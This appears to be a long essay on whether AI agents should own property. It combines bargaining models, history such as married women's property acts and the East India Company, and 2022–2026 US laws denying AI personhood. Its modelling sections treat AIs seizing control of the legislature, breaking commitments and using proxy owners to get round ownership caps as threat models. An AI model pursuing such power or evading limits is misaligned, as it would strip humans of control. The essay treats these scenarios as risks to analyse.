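The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study a different obstacle in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, a society is in one of several states. Each state determines what everyone receives and which groups have the power to move society to another state. A move happens only if one of these groups approves it. Before approving a move, people consider who will hold power afterwards and how they will use it.

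Suppose, for example, that an absolute ruler would prefer a constitutional monarchy. The constitution would give power to the middle class, which would then introduce full democracy, the outcome the ruler likes least. A ruler who cares enough about the future therefore keeps absolute power, even though both the ruler and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy.

The general result is that, among sufficiently patient people, a state is stable if no other *stable* state is better for a group powerful enough to bring it about. An attractive but unstable state doesn't count, because it won't last. An arrangement few people like can therefore survive because every better one would eventually lead to a worse one.

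The following numbers illustrate how this could work with AI property and are not estimates. They show what humans as a group receive in each period.

| Regime | Human payoff per period | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans own | 10 | Humans |
| AIs own under limits | 12 | Humans |
| Shared ownership | 16 | AIs |
| AIs write the rules | 4 | AIs |

In a hypothetical example, humans start with a payoff of 10 per period. They let AIs own property under limits, because this raises the human payoff to 12 and humans can still change the rules. Shared ownership would raise it to 16, perhaps because AIs invest more when they can keep what they earn, but it would also make AIs rich enough to control the legislature. We assume that AIs would take one period to gain control, after which humans would receive 4 per period forever.

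The decision depends on how much humans care about the future. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit that arrives next period. If humans stop at limited ownership, they receive 12 in every period, which is worth 12/(1 − δ) in total. If they go on to shared ownership, they receive 16 once and 4 in every later period, which is worth 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that stopping is better when

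12 > 16 − 12δ, or δ > 1/3.

With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping is worth 120 to humans and going on is worth 52, so they stop at 12. They would prefer shared ownership that lasted forever, which would be worth 160. The AIs would probably prefer it too, since they remain under limits when humans stop.

The length of a period matters a lot. If humans discount the future by 5 percent a year, shared ownership would have to last about 22 years before its benefits outweighed everything that came after. A seventy-year-old voter who thought only of herself might accept that arrangement, but her granddaughter would have good reason to object. The model leaves out this kind of disagreement because it treats humans as a single decision-maker.

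The problem can also start earlier, if even limited ownership would give AIs enough influence to force the next step. Humans would then receive 12 in the first period, 16 in the second, and 4 in every period after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, that sequence is worth 58.8, compared with 100 for staying with humans-only ownership. Humans would therefore refuse to let AIs own anything, although limited ownership in itself would make them better off. They would refuse at any discount factor above about 0.61.

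### What a credible promise would change

If AIs could bind themselves never to take over the rules, shared ownership would give humans a payoff of 16 in every period, and they would agree to it. Ruling out the last step makes the third regime reachable. The AIs would also gain, so such commitments are more than concessions that humans extract.

Humans don't need to be certain that the promise will hold. Suppose the payoffs are the same, the discount factor is 0.9, and the promise will either hold forever or fail after one period. Humans should accept if the chance that it holds is above 63 percent. But if the promise has the same risk of failing in every period, they should accept only if that risk is below about 5.6 percent per period. The second case seems more realistic, because AIs would keep getting new opportunities to rewrite the rules, and new AIs might not feel bound by earlier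 AIs' promises.

AIs might also promise to compensate humans with a generous allowance after the takeover. In the example, the allowance would have to be about 11.6 per period to persuade humans to go ahead, almost as much as the 12 they already have, because a single good period at 16 is worth very little compared with a permanent loss. The allowance would also depend on the AIs' willingness to keep paying it.

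It is much harder to say what would make such a promise credible. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that governments may deliberately make some redistributive programmes hard to change, to hold the parties to a political bargain. Path dependence is useful here. If human and AI property depended on the same registries and contracts, so that AIs couldn't void human titles without casting doubt on their own, AIs would have a reason to leave human titles alone. Whether inherited human property law would bind AIs in this way is disputed.

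A rising party can also limit its own future power to reassure a declining one. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that some rising states have done this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes, and asks why it doesn't happen more often. AIs might similarly accept a permanent ban on owning computing hardware or funding elections. But such a ban would be reliable only if it were protected against repeal. A constitutional clause wouldn't restrain AIs that could amend the constitution, unless they would lose something important by doing so.

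### When change is not gradual

In the 2012 model, whoever holds power has to approve each move, but an invader doesn't need that approval. If a country that had handed its economy to AIs conquered one that hadn't, it could impose a regime that the defeated population would never have accepted. A revolution can do the same from inside. Ordinary legislation can also change the rules very suddenly. After a financial crash that voters blamed on AI traders, a newly elected majority might void every AI title within a week. None of these events has to lead to a bad regime, and a sudden change could even carry a country past an intermediate stage that nobody would have agreed to enter. But people who foresee that a change is dangerous can't avoid it if they have no power to refuse it.

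Rapid shifts in power can also cause gradual bargaining to break down. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be some division that both prefer to war. He argues that they may still fight because the side growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour that division later. The side growing weaker knows this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

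Powell gives an exact condition. Let *B* be the total present value of everything there is to divide, and let *M₁(t)* and *M₂(t)* be what the rising side and the declining side could each secure by force at time *t*. Bargaining fails if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

If the rising side's gain in strength over one period is larger than the surplus from staying at peace, it can't credibly offer the other side enough to keep the peace.

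Suppose humans and AIs are dividing an economy worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 and give the remaining 80 to the winner. AIs would have a 10 percent chance of winning today but a 60 percent chance next year. If humans fight now, they can expect 90 percent of 80, or 72. If they wait, they will have to offer the AIs at least the 48 that the AIs could then expect from fighting, so humans can keep no more than 52. Very patient humans would therefore fight now, perhaps by shutting the AIs down and confiscating their assets. If the AIs' chance of winning were going to rise only to 30 percent, humans could keep up to 76 by waiting, and they would settle.

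Spreading the increase over many years helps to the extent that humans value the good years in between. Humans who cared as much about the distant future as about next year would focus on the eventual 60 percent. The figures also assume that both sides know their chances of winning, but real humans and AIs could badly misjudge them.

In that example, the AIs grow stronger whatever humans do, whereas granting them property rights is a concession that itself makes them stronger. Powell discusses a result by the political scientist James Fearon about states that bargain over territory with military value. Fearon shows that the weaker state gives way rather than fights, even though every concession invites another demand, provided that small concessions cause only small changes in power. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the weaker state indifferent between fighting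 and giving way.

Gradual change prevents war, but it may do so by removing the moment at which the declining side would have resisted. Humans could give AIs the right to own tokens, then shares, then land, without ever finding the next demand worth fighting over, and could lose a great deal this way.

The result no longer holds if one concession causes a big jump in power. Powell's example is a mountain pass that gives its owner a military advantage. If a fight would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, war is certain only when the concession raises the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. For AIs, the closest equivalent to the pass is probably computing hardware, since owning it would end their dependence on hosting companies. A legislature that wanted to avoid a crisis could leave hardware until last or grant it in small amounts.

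Powell adds that a stable arrangement might also end in conflict because deterrence costs money. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Limits on AI ownership would also need permanent enforcement. In the earlier example, if humans spent 3 of their 12 in every period on inspectors and monitoring, they would be left with 9, less than the 10 they had when only humans could own property. Enforcing a complete ban would also cost something, and it isn't obvious whether that would be cheaper than enforcing limits.

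### Exclusion can lock in too

These mechanisms can make the effects of property rules last, whether the rules spread ownership or concentrate it. Economists have traced differences in farm output to land-tenure rules that governments abolished decades earlier. Harré argues that early decisions on AI regulation and deployment may also have lasting effects on who benefits from AI.

A humans-only regime could become entrenched through its guarantors, its database fields and its voters' sense of what is right. An inclusive regime could also become entrenched. If pension funds lent money to AI-owned businesses, voiding AI titles would wipe out retired humans' savings, so they would vote against it. In a regime where only AIs could own things, every new registry, contract and court would be designed for AI owners. After a few decades, readmitting humans might look like an expensive way to help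 people with no influence.

Humans who exclude AIs can still admit them later, but humans excluded by AIs may have no power to get back in. This is a reason to be slow to grant rights that would be hard to withdraw, and to start with rights that leave humans able to change the rules.

But delay also carries risks. Drift can transfer control of assets while the law of ownership stays the same. AIs may also become much more powerful in the meantime, leaving humans to negotiate from a weaker position with less to offer. Humans would benefit from waiting if they used the time to develop promises that both sides could enforce, but otherwise they would mostly lose.

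## What history shows about widening and withdrawing property rights

Between 1839 and 1920, almost every American state gave married women the right to own property. In most states, the legislators who passed these laws were men elected only by men. People with power have seldom chosen to widen ownership on this scale, and economists have tried to determine why these legislators did so and who gained.

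### Coverture and its end

Under coverture, a rule of English common law that most American states inherited, a woman's legal existence merged with her husband's when she married. *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (Geddes and Lueck, 2001) explains that a wife could not make contracts, buy or sell property, sue anyone or write a will. Her husband owned her wages and could tell individual shopkeepers not to sell to her. Single women had nearly the same economic rights as men, so a woman usually lost her rights when she married and regained them if her husband died.

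The Mississippi Legislature's 1839 *Act for the Protection and Preservation of the Rights and Property of Married Women*, one of the first American laws to widen ownership, let a wife hold property in her own name, provided it did not come from her husband. *Betsy Love and the Mississippi Married Women's Property Act of 1839* (Howe, 2005) traces the law to a lawsuit over an enslaved person owned by Betsy Love, a Chickasaw woman, whose husband's creditor had tried to seize that person. The act also confirmed that a woman kept title to any slaves she owned when she married, but her husband still managed their work and kept what they produced.

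Most early acts were similarly partial. According to *The Oregon Donation Act of 1850*, a history of federal law on wives' property, they generally stopped a husband's creditors from taking his wife's property but otherwise changed coverture only slightly. New York's act of 1848 took away a husband's power to dispose of his wife's money and shares, but a court later found that the power had been "lodged nowhere". An 1849 amendment was meant to give the wife that power, but it used technical terms that apply only to land. Wives did not clearly gain control of their own shares until 1860. Writers disagree about whether Mississippi, Maine or Massachusetts reformed first, partly because the laws were so piecemeal.

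Geddes and Lueck count a state as fully reformed once wives controlled both their separate property and their earnings. None of 27 states met that standard in 1840, but 30 of 38 did in 1880 and 45 of 48 did in 1920.

### Why men gave up the power

Geddes and Lueck argue that households came to lose too much income under coverture. In their model, a husband is like an employer who owns everything his wife produces but can't watch her all day. He can tell whether routine chores get done, but not easily whether she is running a shop well. If he keeps the profit, she has little reason to run it well or to learn how. If supervision took no time or effort, the couple would produce the same amount whichever spouse owned what. Because it does, letting wives own their earnings becomes more valuable as wages rise and work becomes more skilled. The husband may gain as well, because the household is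 richer.

The exceptions to coverture fit this account fairly well: it weakened first where a wife had a lot of property to look after or where her husband couldn't supervise her. The queen of England could buy land and sue without her husband. Some colonies let sailors' wives run businesses while their husbands were at sea. Twelve states had equity courts, which enforced private settlements that let a wife keep control of her property. In a sample of 638 settlements from South Carolina, 30 percent of the husbands called themselves planters and another 22 percent gentlemen or esquires.

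The main statistical test compares 48 states at each census from 1850 to 1920. States were more likely to have both laws if more of their people lived in large cities, more girls attended school and wealth per person was higher. The estimated chance that a state had both laws is about 75 percent when all three measures are at their averages, and between 12 and 20 percent when all three are one standard deviation lower.

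Some other results fit the theory poorly. States with equity courts should have had less need for new laws, but they were more likely to pass them in the version with the most controls. States with older women's suffrage organisations were also more likely to reform, so pressure from women may have mattered. A state was less likely to have both laws if more of its neighbours did, so reform didn't spread by imitation.

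Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, object that the reforms came too early for this explanation. In 1920, decades after most of the acts, only 5 percent of married American women were in the labour force. They also cite Roberts, who found that more women worked in the states without the laws.

Doepke and Tertilt think that men were concerned about their daughters. In their model, a man would like his own wife to have no rights, because he loses any power she gains. But he benefits if other men's wives have rights. One of those wives is his daughter, and he wants her husband to treat her well. Others are raising the children his own children will marry. Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more than fathers about children's welfare, so mothers with more power will educate those children better. He can only vote for all wives to have rights or for none to. When education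 pays little, he prefers none. As it pays more, his concern for his children and grandchildren grows until he votes to give all wives rights.

The timing fits this theory better. American women had almost seven children on average in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900, while primary schooling expanded from fewer than half of children in 1840 to nearly all by the end of the century. In the London *Times*, the share of articles mentioning women's rights that also mentioned education rose from 23 percent in 1840–1869 to 41 percent in 1870–1899. Doepke and Tertilt warn against reading much into the newspaper counts. They also admit that every family in the model is the same, whereas reformers often talked about protecting the few women with irresponsible husbands.

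*Married Women's Economic Rights Reform in State Legislatures and Courts, 1839–1920* (2018) offers a more mundane explanation, arguing that the new rights were often a by-product of other aims, such as debt relief. After the financial panic of 1837, for example, states wanted to keep a bankrupt man's family from losing everything, and putting some property beyond his creditors' reach was a simple way to do that.

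Debt relief probably best explains the earliest acts, which did little except keep creditors away, but it doesn't explain why states later let wives keep their wages. For those laws, the argument about daughters fits the dates better than the argument about jobs, but the state data can't clearly separate the two because cities, schools and wealth grew together. Doepke and Tertilt also report that wealth loses statistical significance once an analysis includes birth rates.

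### Who gained

Under coverture, a bride's money, shares and bank deposits became her husband's property. Her land and buildings stayed in her name. Her husband controlled them and kept the rent, but he could not sell them without her permission. Parents therefore had a good reason to give a daughter a house instead of a bank deposit. Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi (2019), in *Women's Liberation as a Financial Innovation*, argue that this reduced savings in banks. They argue that when married women gained property rights, families held more financial assets, which increased the supply of credit and moved workers out of farming.

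Slides that Hazan and colleagues prepared in 2018 give the details. Six states reformed between the censuses of 1860 and 1870, both of which asked households about their property. The moveable share of a household's assets barely changed in those states, going from 42.1 to 41.9 percent, while in the other states it fell from 45.9 to 44.7 percent. Reform therefore appears to have prevented a decline in the share rather than increased it. After adjustments for differences between states and households, the effect is about 2 percentage points. Comparisons along state borders suggest an effect of 4 to 6 points, but it disappears without the adjustments for state characteristics.

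Interest rates fell by between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points after reform, a large drop given an average rate of about 8 percent. To see how easily chance could produce such results, Hazan and colleagues randomly reassigned the reform dates among states many times. The random dates produced a matching fall in interest rates in only 0.4 percent of trials, but matching growth in deposits in about 6 percent and in loans in about 12 percent. The evidence that reform increased lending is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowered interest rates.

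The share of men working outside farming rose by about 3 percentage points around the time of reform and, in the main estimates, by 5 to 8 points after three decades. In most of the border comparisons, the gain is close to zero after twenty years. The effect on employment may have been temporary, or the longer-run estimates may reflect other differences between the states.

Wives gained the most. According to Hazan and colleagues, the economic historian Mary Beth Combs found that England's act of 1870 raised the wife's share of household property from 23.8 to 38 percent. Parents gained a safe way to leave money to daughters, and borrowers and manufacturers gained cheaper credit. Husbands lost control, and their creditors lost assets they could previously have seized. Hardly anyone seems to have planned the financial gains. Hazan and colleagues found no sign in House of Commons records that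 members wanted to correct the distortion in savings. One member warned that reform would "completely revolutionise the whole system of credit" in retail trade.

An AI agent that can control tokens but can't hold title faces a similar distortion. It has a reason to keep its wealth in a wallet, even if the money would do more good in a building or a business. Letting AI agents hold title might therefore benefit people who never deal with an AI, as the end of coverture benefited men who wanted a loan.

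The argument about expensive supervision applies fairly directly to AI agents, but the argument about daughters doesn't, because the men who voted for reform had a personal stake in women's rights that humans don't have in rights for AIs. Tertilt, Doepke and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Women's Rights*, point out that men are the fathers, husbands and sons of women, while many people never meet members of other excluded groups. They also find that richer countries give women more rights, but that the link mostly disappears after they account for birth rates and women's employment, so growth alone may not persuade anyone to share ownership.

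### Owners under limits: the peculium and mortmain

Expensive supervision doesn't always lead to ownership, as Roman slavery shows. A Roman master could let a slave manage a fund called a peculium, which might contain money, goods, a shop or other slaves. The slave traded with it, sometimes on a large scale, but the master owned it and could take it back. Chesterman mentions that Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have compared AI systems to slaves with a peculium, who lacked legal personality but were more than agents of their masters.

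People who traded with the slave could sue the master, usually only up to the value of the fund. This gave the master something like limited liability and made customers willing to extend credit to the slave. The chance to buy their freedom gave slaves a reason to work hard, and many saved enough from the fund to buy it. But the master had to honour a bargain about money he already owned, and a slave generally had no court to turn to if he refused.

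This exclusive regime lasted for centuries. Masters got most of the benefits of having capable people run businesses, without making them owners. Humans could treat AI agents the same way for a long time, so even if the agents are useful in business, they may not get to own property.

In medieval England, a lord collected a payment when a tenant died and an heir took over the land, managed the land if the heir was a child, and got it back if there was no heir. The Church could also hold title to land, but an abbey never died, so every gift of land to an abbey ended this income permanently. In 1279, Edward I prohibited such gifts in the Statute of Mortmain, whose name comes from the French for "dead hand".

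The prohibition soon became closer to a tax, because the Crown sold licences for exceptions. Donors also avoided it by giving land to friends, who held the title while the Church took the income. Parliament extended the prohibition to these arrangements in 1391, more than a century after the original statute. A cap on AI ownership could be weakened in the same two ways, because governments would be tempted to sell exemptions and humans could hold assets on an AI's behalf.

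The Church held a large share of England's land until Henry VIII's government closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540, seized their estates and sold much of the land to laymen. The economy did not collapse. Expropriation is most destructive when it makes everyone's property insecure. In this case, the government took land from one class of owner and passed most of it to people whose titles the courts would protect, so other landowners had little reason to stop farming.

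### Russia after 1917

The usual example of such destruction is War Communism, the economic system of Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised the banks and then industry, eventually including workshops with one or two workers. They banned private trade in food and sent armed brigades to take grain from peasants. Guive Assadi, who wrote *The case for AI property rights*, uses this episode to argue that economies collapse when governments abolish property. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

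*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) broadly confirms the scale of the disaster. The table gives its estimates of output as a percentage of the 1913 level, within the Soviet Union's interwar borders.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 | 44 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 | 54 |
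| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 54 |

Russia's large-scale industrial output fell by more than 80 percent, but about a third of that decline had happened by 1917, mostly before the Bolsheviks took power. National income roughly halved between 1917 and 1920.

It is harder to say how much of the collapse confiscation caused, because Russia was also fighting a civil war. Harrison and Markevich give several reasons to blame policy. Output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and fell most in the industries that the state took over early. Between 1917 and 1919, the area that peasants sowed shrank by a fifth in provinces with fighting, but also by 12 percent in provinces without any. Production did not recover when the fighting stopped. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were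 probably the first cause of the disruption, but add that nobody has yet done a definitive study.

Peasants had little reason to grow more than they could eat if the state took the rest. The historian Lars Lih points out that they had little reason even without requisitioning, because there was almost nothing in the shops to buy. The famine of 1921, which may have killed more than five million people through hunger and disease, followed bad weather as well as years of requisitioning.

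On paper, the Bolsheviks transferred the great estates to the state, but in practice peasant communities took most of the land and divided it among themselves. Assadi's claim that the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land in the country therefore needs correcting. The account also needs correcting because the peasants had no secure right to the harvest. A title to land is worth much less if someone else can take whatever the land produces.

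Assadi also stresses that Lenin gave up on abolishing property within a few years. According to Harrison and Markevich, however, the Bolsheviks intensified the policy in 1920, after industry had collapsed, and would have continued it indefinitely. They retreated only when sailors at the Kronstadt naval base and peasants in Tambov threatened a new civil war. The economic damage hurt almost everyone in Russia, but it did not by itself stop the Bolsheviks, who had won the war and were still in power.

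### Taking property from one group

Assadi also discusses cases where a stronger society took property from a weaker one and argues that total expropriation was rarer and less rational than people assume.

Assadi contrasts two presidents' approaches to the Cherokees. Thomas Jefferson wanted to teach Native Americans to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could trade the rest for tools and training. Andrew Jackson broke the government's agreements and supported expelling the Cherokees from Georgia. Assadi considers Jackson's approach a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder.

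The contrast between the two presidents is overstated. In the interview, Assadi concedes that Jefferson's purchases would have been partly coerced. Jefferson's government also promised Georgia in 1802 to end Native American claims to land in the state. In a private letter the next year, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to repay it.

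By 1830, the Cherokees had done much of what Jefferson had asked. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and some owned plantations worked by slaves. In 1832, the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. In 1835, a small faction signed a treaty giving up the land, despite the Cherokee government's objections, and soldiers expelled most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 people died. In the same decade, the United States removed the Chickasaws, Betsy Love's nation, from Mississippi.

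Whether the expulsion was irrational depends on whose interests count. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white residents by lottery, so the winners got farms for almost nothing. Taxpayers and settlers elsewhere bore much of the burden of later wars. Expropriation can be bad for a country as a whole and still very attractive to the people who would get the property.

Assadi's best example of rational total expropriation is Tasmania. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the island's people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had very simple technology. Assadi says they had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them and moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most died.

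Assadi acknowledges that researchers dispute how much technology the Tasmanians had lost, and the claim about negotiation is doubtful. In the early 1830s, the colony sent George Augustus Robinson to persuade the remaining groups to stop fighting, and most eventually went with him. In 1846, several people from the Flinders Island settlement petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement with the governor. The historian Henry Reynolds takes this agreement seriously and argues that the colony broke it. If he is right, the Tasmanians could make a bargain but had no way to enforce it. They also did not die out entirely. Assadi mentions one surviving community, descended from Tasmanian women and European seal hunters, but doubts most other claims of descent. Thousands of people now identify as Aboriginal Tasmanians.

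The Indian princes did much better. Assadi notes that the ruling family of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them in 1948. It was one of several hundred princely families whose states covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent in 1947. The British found it cheaper to rule through them than to replace them.

The property of India's princes was not fully secure under British rule. In the 1840s and 1850s, the East India Company, which then governed British India, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. In 1853, it made Hyderabad hand over the administration of Berar, a rich cotton province, to pay for troops. Some of the dispossessed joined a large rebellion in 1857. The next year, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' treaties. The British kept that promise fairly well, partly because they now needed the princes as allies. The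 arrangement barely outlasted British rule. India took Hyderabad by force in 1948 and ended the princes' state allowances in 1971.

These cases don't support a simple rule about whether stronger groups take weaker groups' property. The princes kept most of their wealth while they were useful to the people who could have taken it. The Cherokees were integrated into the American economy and had won in the US Supreme Court, but neither protected them from neighbours who wanted their land. Whether AIs would have better reasons for restraint is a separate question.

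### How long the effects last

*History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) compares Indian districts where British officials gave different people rights over land. In some districts, landlords collected the land tax from peasants and held the property rights. In others, the British dealt directly with cultivators or with villages. India abolished the landlords' position in the early 1950s, but in later decades wheat yields were 23 percent higher and infant mortality was 40 percent lower in districts that had never had landlords.

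Banerjee and Iyer use the date of conquest to address the possibility that officials may have chosen landlords for places that were already worse off. Between 1820 and 1856, British administrators generally preferred to deal with cultivators, so districts conquered then were less likely to get landlords, for reasons that had little to do with their soil. Districts without landlords still did better in this comparison. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen later argued that Banerjee and Iyer had misclassified one large region, the Central Provinces, and that correcting this greatly weakens the results for farming.

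Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a forced labour system that ran from 1573 to 1812. Spanish rulers made more than 200 communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the boundary of the area subject to the system with districts just outside it, assuming they were otherwise similar. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 percent less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

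Land ownership seems to be part of the reason. The colonial government kept large estates out of the mining area because they would have competed for workers. Estate owners outside the area had secure titles and enough influence to get roads built, while peasants inside it farmed communal land, often without enforceable titles. Places without large landowners therefore did worse in Peru, although they did better in India. Secure ownership and influence over the government may matter more than how widely land is shared.

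The economist Morgan Kelly has criticised studies of this kind in general. Neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Standard tests can therefore make a coincidence look like a lasting effect, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. It still seems likely that early decisions about who owns land can have effects long after governments reverse them.

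### Owners who copy themselves, never age and outperform everyone

When men voted to let wives own property, they knew roughly how many owners they were admitting, and none of the historical groups could double in number overnight. Medieval donors evaded the mortmain laws by finding friends to hold land for the Church, but these had to be real people, who might die, quarrel or keep the land. An AI could create the owners it needed to hold assets on its behalf. History is therefore little guide to how well limits on each owner would work, except that people found ways around such limits even when doing so was much harder.

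We have better evidence about owners who don't age. If the agent with $50,000 earned 5 percent a year after inflation and spent nothing, it would have about $865 million after 200 years. The medieval Church had a similar advantage, because it never had to divide its land among heirs. But it spent much of its income, and a king eventually took the monasteries' estates, a risk that an owner who doesn't age would face with every change of government.

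The hardest case to judge from history is an owner who becomes more capable than everyone else. After England's 1870 reform of married women's property rights, wives held 38 percent of household property, so men did not have to wonder whether women would soon own nearly everything. In Tasmania and North America, the stronger group came from outside and never asked the weaker one for permission to own property.

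The closest precedent for AI agents owning property may be the East India Company, a legal person that didn't age. In 1698, India's Mughal rulers let it acquire the right to collect rents in three villages on the site of modern Calcutta. It was then a minor landholder under Mughal law. It grew rich from trade, hired soldiers to protect its warehouses and defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757. By 1765, it was collecting the taxes of the whole province, and in 1793 it rewrote Bengal's property law, creating some of the landlords whom Banerjee and Iyer studied. The Company had a private army and the support of the British navy, and many other foreign companies traded in Asia without conquering anyone. Still, it went from collecting rents in three villages to governing Bengal in only 67 years.

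## What AI agents can hold today, in law and in practice

Unlike the East India Company, which began as a lawful holder of rights in three villages, AI agents have no legal rights to start from. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) finds that no court or government has recognised an AI or a robot as a person, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that a robot named Sophia had become a citizen. The government never released any documents, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. Since then, four American states have passed laws against AI personhood, while payment companies and software developers have given AI agents more and more ways to spend money.

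### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mostly worried about farm animals and natural resources, and AI was one item on a list. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which, read literally, included humans and companies, so she replaced it within a week. The final text, in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), limits the animal category to nonhuman animals and preserves the status of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho recognised before July 2022.

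A court could read that last clause as protecting only the companies that existed in 2022, or as protecting companies as a kind of entity. The second reading seems much more likely, since nobody wanted to stop people from founding companies. If it is right, a company whose decisions an AI makes is as much a legal person in Idaho as any other company.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), as enacted, only excludes AI from the general definition of "person" in the state's laws, so a later statute could still give AIs a particular right by naming them. An early draft went further and denied AIs both personhood and "any right personhood entails", which would presumably have included the right to own a bank account, whatever status the AI had.

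Utah's 2024 law is broader. It forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood to include the rights and duties of "a person other than an individual", such as a company, so an AI in Utah can have neither a human's legal status nor a company's. The ban on recognition also seems to stop a Utah court from treating an AI as a person even if another state or country has made it one. An animal rights group challenged the law, but Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the suit on procedural grounds in May 2025.

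Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the word "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine". The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate passed it 26 to 6. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed robots as chief executives.

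Other states have tried to do the same, with mixed success.

| State | What the measure does | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from the general definition of "person" | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Stops every branch of government from granting or recognising AI personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" | Enacted in April 2026 |
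| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House, died in the Senate in May 2026 |
| Ohio | Also bars AIs from owning property and managing companies | In a House committee, with no hearing listed after November 2025 |
| Missouri | Denies legal status to AI | Cleared a second House committee in spring 2026 |
| Washington and South Carolina | Copy Utah's list of excluded entities | Introduced |
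| Kentucky | Confirms that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead from 14 May. Like Idaho's law, it would have let existing entities keep their legal status. This exemption would have covered any municipality, corporation, partnership, nonprofit or other legal entity that the law recognised before 1 November 2026.

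Sponsors in several of these states are mainly concerned with blame. Cody Maynard, who introduced Oklahoma's bill, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to make sure "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The Kentucky proposal has a similar aim, and *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) identifies its sponsor as a Democrat, so the idea isn't confined to Republicans. Hardly anyone in these debates discusses what an AI might own, and the effect on ownership is largely a by-product of a dispute about something else, as it was with the early laws on married women's property.

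### Ohio's rule on property

Ohio's bill is the exception because it deals with property directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar any AI from being recognised as "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. It would attribute anything an AI generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

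Under that rule, a court must look for a human or a company behind every wallet, but the rule doesn't settle which one. Suppose one firm develops an agent, a second installs it for a client, and the client runs it. Each of the three could count as the responsible person, and the bill doesn't rank them. The ban on "controlling" property is also weaker than it sounds, because the network will still accept an agent's signature even if a legislature refuses to recognise the agent's control of the wallet.

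The bill also covers AI-run companies, which the other states do not address. An AI could not serve as an officer, director or manager, and any such appointment would be void. A human director who signs whatever an AI drafts would probably still comply with that section, but she might be found negligent under another, which covers owners who fail to supervise an AI.

The bill has not advanced for a year. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three hearings in the autumn of 2025, and the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill at the last one. Ohio's two-year legislative session ends on 31 December 2026, so the sponsor will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027 unless both chambers pass it this month.

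### Machines as inventors and authors

Courts have considered whether an AI system can be named as the inventor on a patent. The American inventor Stephen Thaler applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named DABUS, a system he had built, as the inventor. He claimed the patents for himself, not for DABUS, on the ground that he owned the system.

Stephen Thaler's best argument for owning the inventions of his AI system, DABUS, was that the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The UK Supreme Court rejected this in December 2023 because the rule about calves applies to new physical things, and an invention isn't one. Under British patent law, the right to a patent starts with a human inventor, and anyone else must get it from that inventor in a way the law recognises. DABUS was not a person, so it had no right to pass on to Thaler.

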